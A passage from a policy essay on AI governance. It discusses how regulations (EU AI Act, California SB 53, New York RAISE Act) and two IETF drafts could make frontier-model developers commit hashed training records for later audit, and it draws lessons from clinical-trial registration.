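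Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the law. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), they commit to keeping old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, controlling its integrity, and protecting it from "unintended alterations". That wording covers accidental corruption more clearly than deliberate edits, and nobody outside the company holds a fingerprint that would expose such an edit.

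*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs for some high-risk systems from December 2027 and for others from August 2028. These logs are for monitoring how a system operates and don't cover how its developer trained the model.

The EU also has a duty that resembles registering a run. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the notification can be due before training is complete. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that this is because developers have to reserve computing power in advance. The 60-day example run, at 3 × 10^25 operations, would cross the threshold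 after about 20 days, but its developer would know from the start that it would do so. The notification has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it doesn't have to include the configuration or a schedule of commitments.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, and have a model withdrawn. These are the powers a recipient would need, but the Commission has no commitments to check a developer's answers against.

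*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, over three times the example run's total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. Any developer of such a model must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a company redacts a published document, it must keep the redacted information for five years.

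None of these duties covers training logs. But the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Committed test results could show what a company knew when it made such a statement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority as broad. The office might try to require developers to commit training records,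 but developers could argue that it lacks the power to do so.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Most of the training is over by then. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't confirm whether it also covers training records.

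### Two internet drafts

A legal duty to commit would need a standard format, and two individual internet drafts from 2026 offer parts of one. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many internet standards. The IETF hasn't adopted either draft as a standard. A draft is valid for at most six months, and the IETF warns readers to treat it only as work in progress.

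*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes a chain of signed statements. The developer signs a Merkle root of the training documents, then a hash of the finished weights, then a record of where it deployed the model. The server signs each answer, so a user could trace an answer back to a dataset. However, the chain has no statement between the dataset and the finished weights, so it would not cover the 60 days in between. The draft expired on 2 October 2026.

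*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026), a draft that expires on 17 February 2027, proposes a register of the AI systems an organization has deployed. Each field in a record has its own salted hash, and whoever runs the register must get an outside timestamp for the register's latest hash at least once a day.

The register doesn't cover training runs either, but the operator's signed statement would suit them well. About once a quarter, the operator signs a statement of what the register is meant to cover, how the operator looks for unregistered systems, and which gaps it knows about. In its own statement, an AI developer could list its data centers and explain how it would find an unregistered run. If an auditor then discovered such a run in one of those data centers, the run would contradict what the developer had signed. Reilly acknowledges that the statement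 doesn't detect omissions, and expects that the most likely failure is people mistaking a verified register for proof of good governance.

### Registering the run and keeping the files

The recipient can't tell that a commitment is missing unless it knows that a run is under way. The United Nations brief on verification describes a way to enforce registration. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check for that notification before giving them access to enough chips to train it. This check wouldn't stop a developer that owns its data center from training a model without registering it.

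The developer must then keep the files, since a hash of a deleted file proves nothing about what it contained. The rule should specify which files to keep and for how long, and should require the developer to keep the salts too. Ten years would match the EU's code of practice. At the storage price used earlier, keeping a checkpoint from each day of the 60-day run for ten years would cost about $1.5 million. A regulator could require the small files for the full period and let the developer delete most of the checkpoints once an auditor has tested a sample.

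Privacy law may require a developer to delete part of a record. In Reilly's register, the organization destroys the value and its salt, then adds a dated entry that identifies the field and gives the grounds for the deletion. The old hash stays, but nobody can open it. Reilly knows of no jurisdiction that has settled whether this satisfies a legal duty to erase.

Deletion is a bigger problem for training records, because an auditor can't replay a batch exactly if one of its documents is missing. A developer could also use privacy as an excuse to destroy an awkward file. The developer should therefore have to notify the auditor early enough for the auditor to test the affected segment before the file is deleted.

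### When a commitment is late

Suppose the developer's connection fails at 2:30 a.m. and returns at 11:30, so that nine hourly commitments don't arrive. The developer should report the outage by another route as soon as its staff notice, keep hashing its records every hour, and send the nine hashes, marked as late, when the connection returns. The recipient can then vouch only that those records existed by 11:30, so staff had up to nine and a half hours to alter the oldest of them. The auditor can then choose extra segments from that night for replay.

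A single outage means little, but a long series would be suspicious. If the connection normally fails about once a month and the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in 60 days is about 1 in 20,000. The regulator could agree with the developer beforehand on a normal outage rate and send inspectors if outages become much more frequent.

### Accident or deceit

A file that doesn't match its hash is harder to judge because, like a failed replay, it may result from accident or deceit. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The paper warns against acting on ambiguous technical evidence, citing the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

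In the running example, an accident and a deliberate edit could look very similar. Computers usually store the character 3 as 00110011 and the character 1 as 00110001. These differ by one bit, so a memory fault could change a recorded 35,000 agent steps to 15,000.

The auditor can test this explanation much as Ayer did with DigiCert's damaged log, by flipping each bit of the file in turn and checking whether the hash then matches. For a 4-kilobyte file, that takes about 33,000 attempts and less than a second. In the example, none would match, because the engineer also added 20,000 steps to the dialogue phase. The developer could also keep two copies of each file in separate places, since an accident would rarely damage both.

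The agreed procedure that Cankaya calls for would use increasingly thorough investigations to establish either technical error or malice. Cankaya doesn't specify the steps, but asks what could be learned from chemical, biological and nuclear inspections. Under one possible procedure, the developer would have a week to produce its second copy, and engineers from both sides would then have a month to look for a fault. A panel that neither side controls would make the final decision.

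If the evidence on a single file is inconclusive, the panel could record the file as unexplained and find against the developer only if unexplained files became much more common than the known fault rate would predict. That would protect honest developers, but it would also let a dishonest one get away with an occasional false record. For rules where one violation could do serious harm, the panel would need to investigate every unexplained file more thoroughly.

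### What happened with clinical trials

Medical researchers make a similar commitment. Before a clinical trial starts, they register the outcomes they plan to measure, such as deaths or blood pressure, in a public database that dates the entry. Registration is meant to stop them from choosing the most flattering results afterwards. The United States and many other places require it by law.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015, and compared the reported outcomes with those the researchers had specified before each trial. It took the specified outcomes from the trial's protocol if that was public, and from the registry entry otherwise. If a report openly declared a change, *COMPare* counted the outcome as correctly reported.

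They found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The published papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes that the researchers had added without declaring them as new, more than five per trial.

All five journals had endorsed a guideline that requires researchers to report their planned outcomes and explain any changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter. Editors also disagreed with what the guideline counted as a breach. *Annals of Internal Medicine*, for instance, suggested that researchers could switch outcomes if this didn't affect the main results.

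The study is good evidence that people often depart from a dated plan when nobody routinely compares the plan with the result, though it covered only six weeks and five journals. It doesn't show that the researchers meant to mislead anyone, or how much worse reporting would be without registration.

Training commitments would be even easier to neglect, because outsiders can't read them and replay can take weeks, whereas Goldacre and colleagues needed only one to seven hours to check each trial. A law that requires commitments should therefore fund a minimum number of audits. Auditors could publish how many commitments they opened and how many failed. These counts would show whether anyone was checking but wouldn't reveal the records. The regulator should define in advance which undeclared changes count as violations.

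### Why developers might accept or object

A developer that follows the rules has good reason to want evidence that it does. If someone accuses it of training on banned data or hiding a dangerous test result, it can open records that it committed before the dispute began. In California, those records could help show that the company made a statement about risk in good faith. They could also help it win customers. McKernon and colleagues propose fining businesses that use an advanced model without checking that its developer has registered it, and a similar rule for training records would make committed records a condition of sale.

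Sending the hashes costs very little, so objections about cost are mostly about storage, staff time and making training repeatable. Secrecy is a bigger worry, because a leak during an audit could cost a company far more than the rest of the scheme.

Legal exposure may be the most serious objection. Suppose a model passed a test for a dangerous ability in the third week of training and the staff continued training it without telling anyone. The company might have routinely deleted the metrics if it had no duty to keep them. If it did have that duty, a court could order it to produce them, and the commitments would make it very hard to dispute when the metrics were recorded. Even a careful company might worry that a lawyer could quote an engineer's offhand note out of context.

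Some developers would respond by recording less, which would leave an inspector worse off than today. To prevent this, the rule should list the tests and metrics that every developer has to log. It could also reduce penalties for developers that promptly report their own mistakes. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. A similar exemption for audit files would stop competitors from using that law to get them, although a court could still order their release.

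A developer that volunteers takes on these risks while its competitors keep logs they can edit. Companies would have less reason to resist if the duty started on the same day for every developer of large models.
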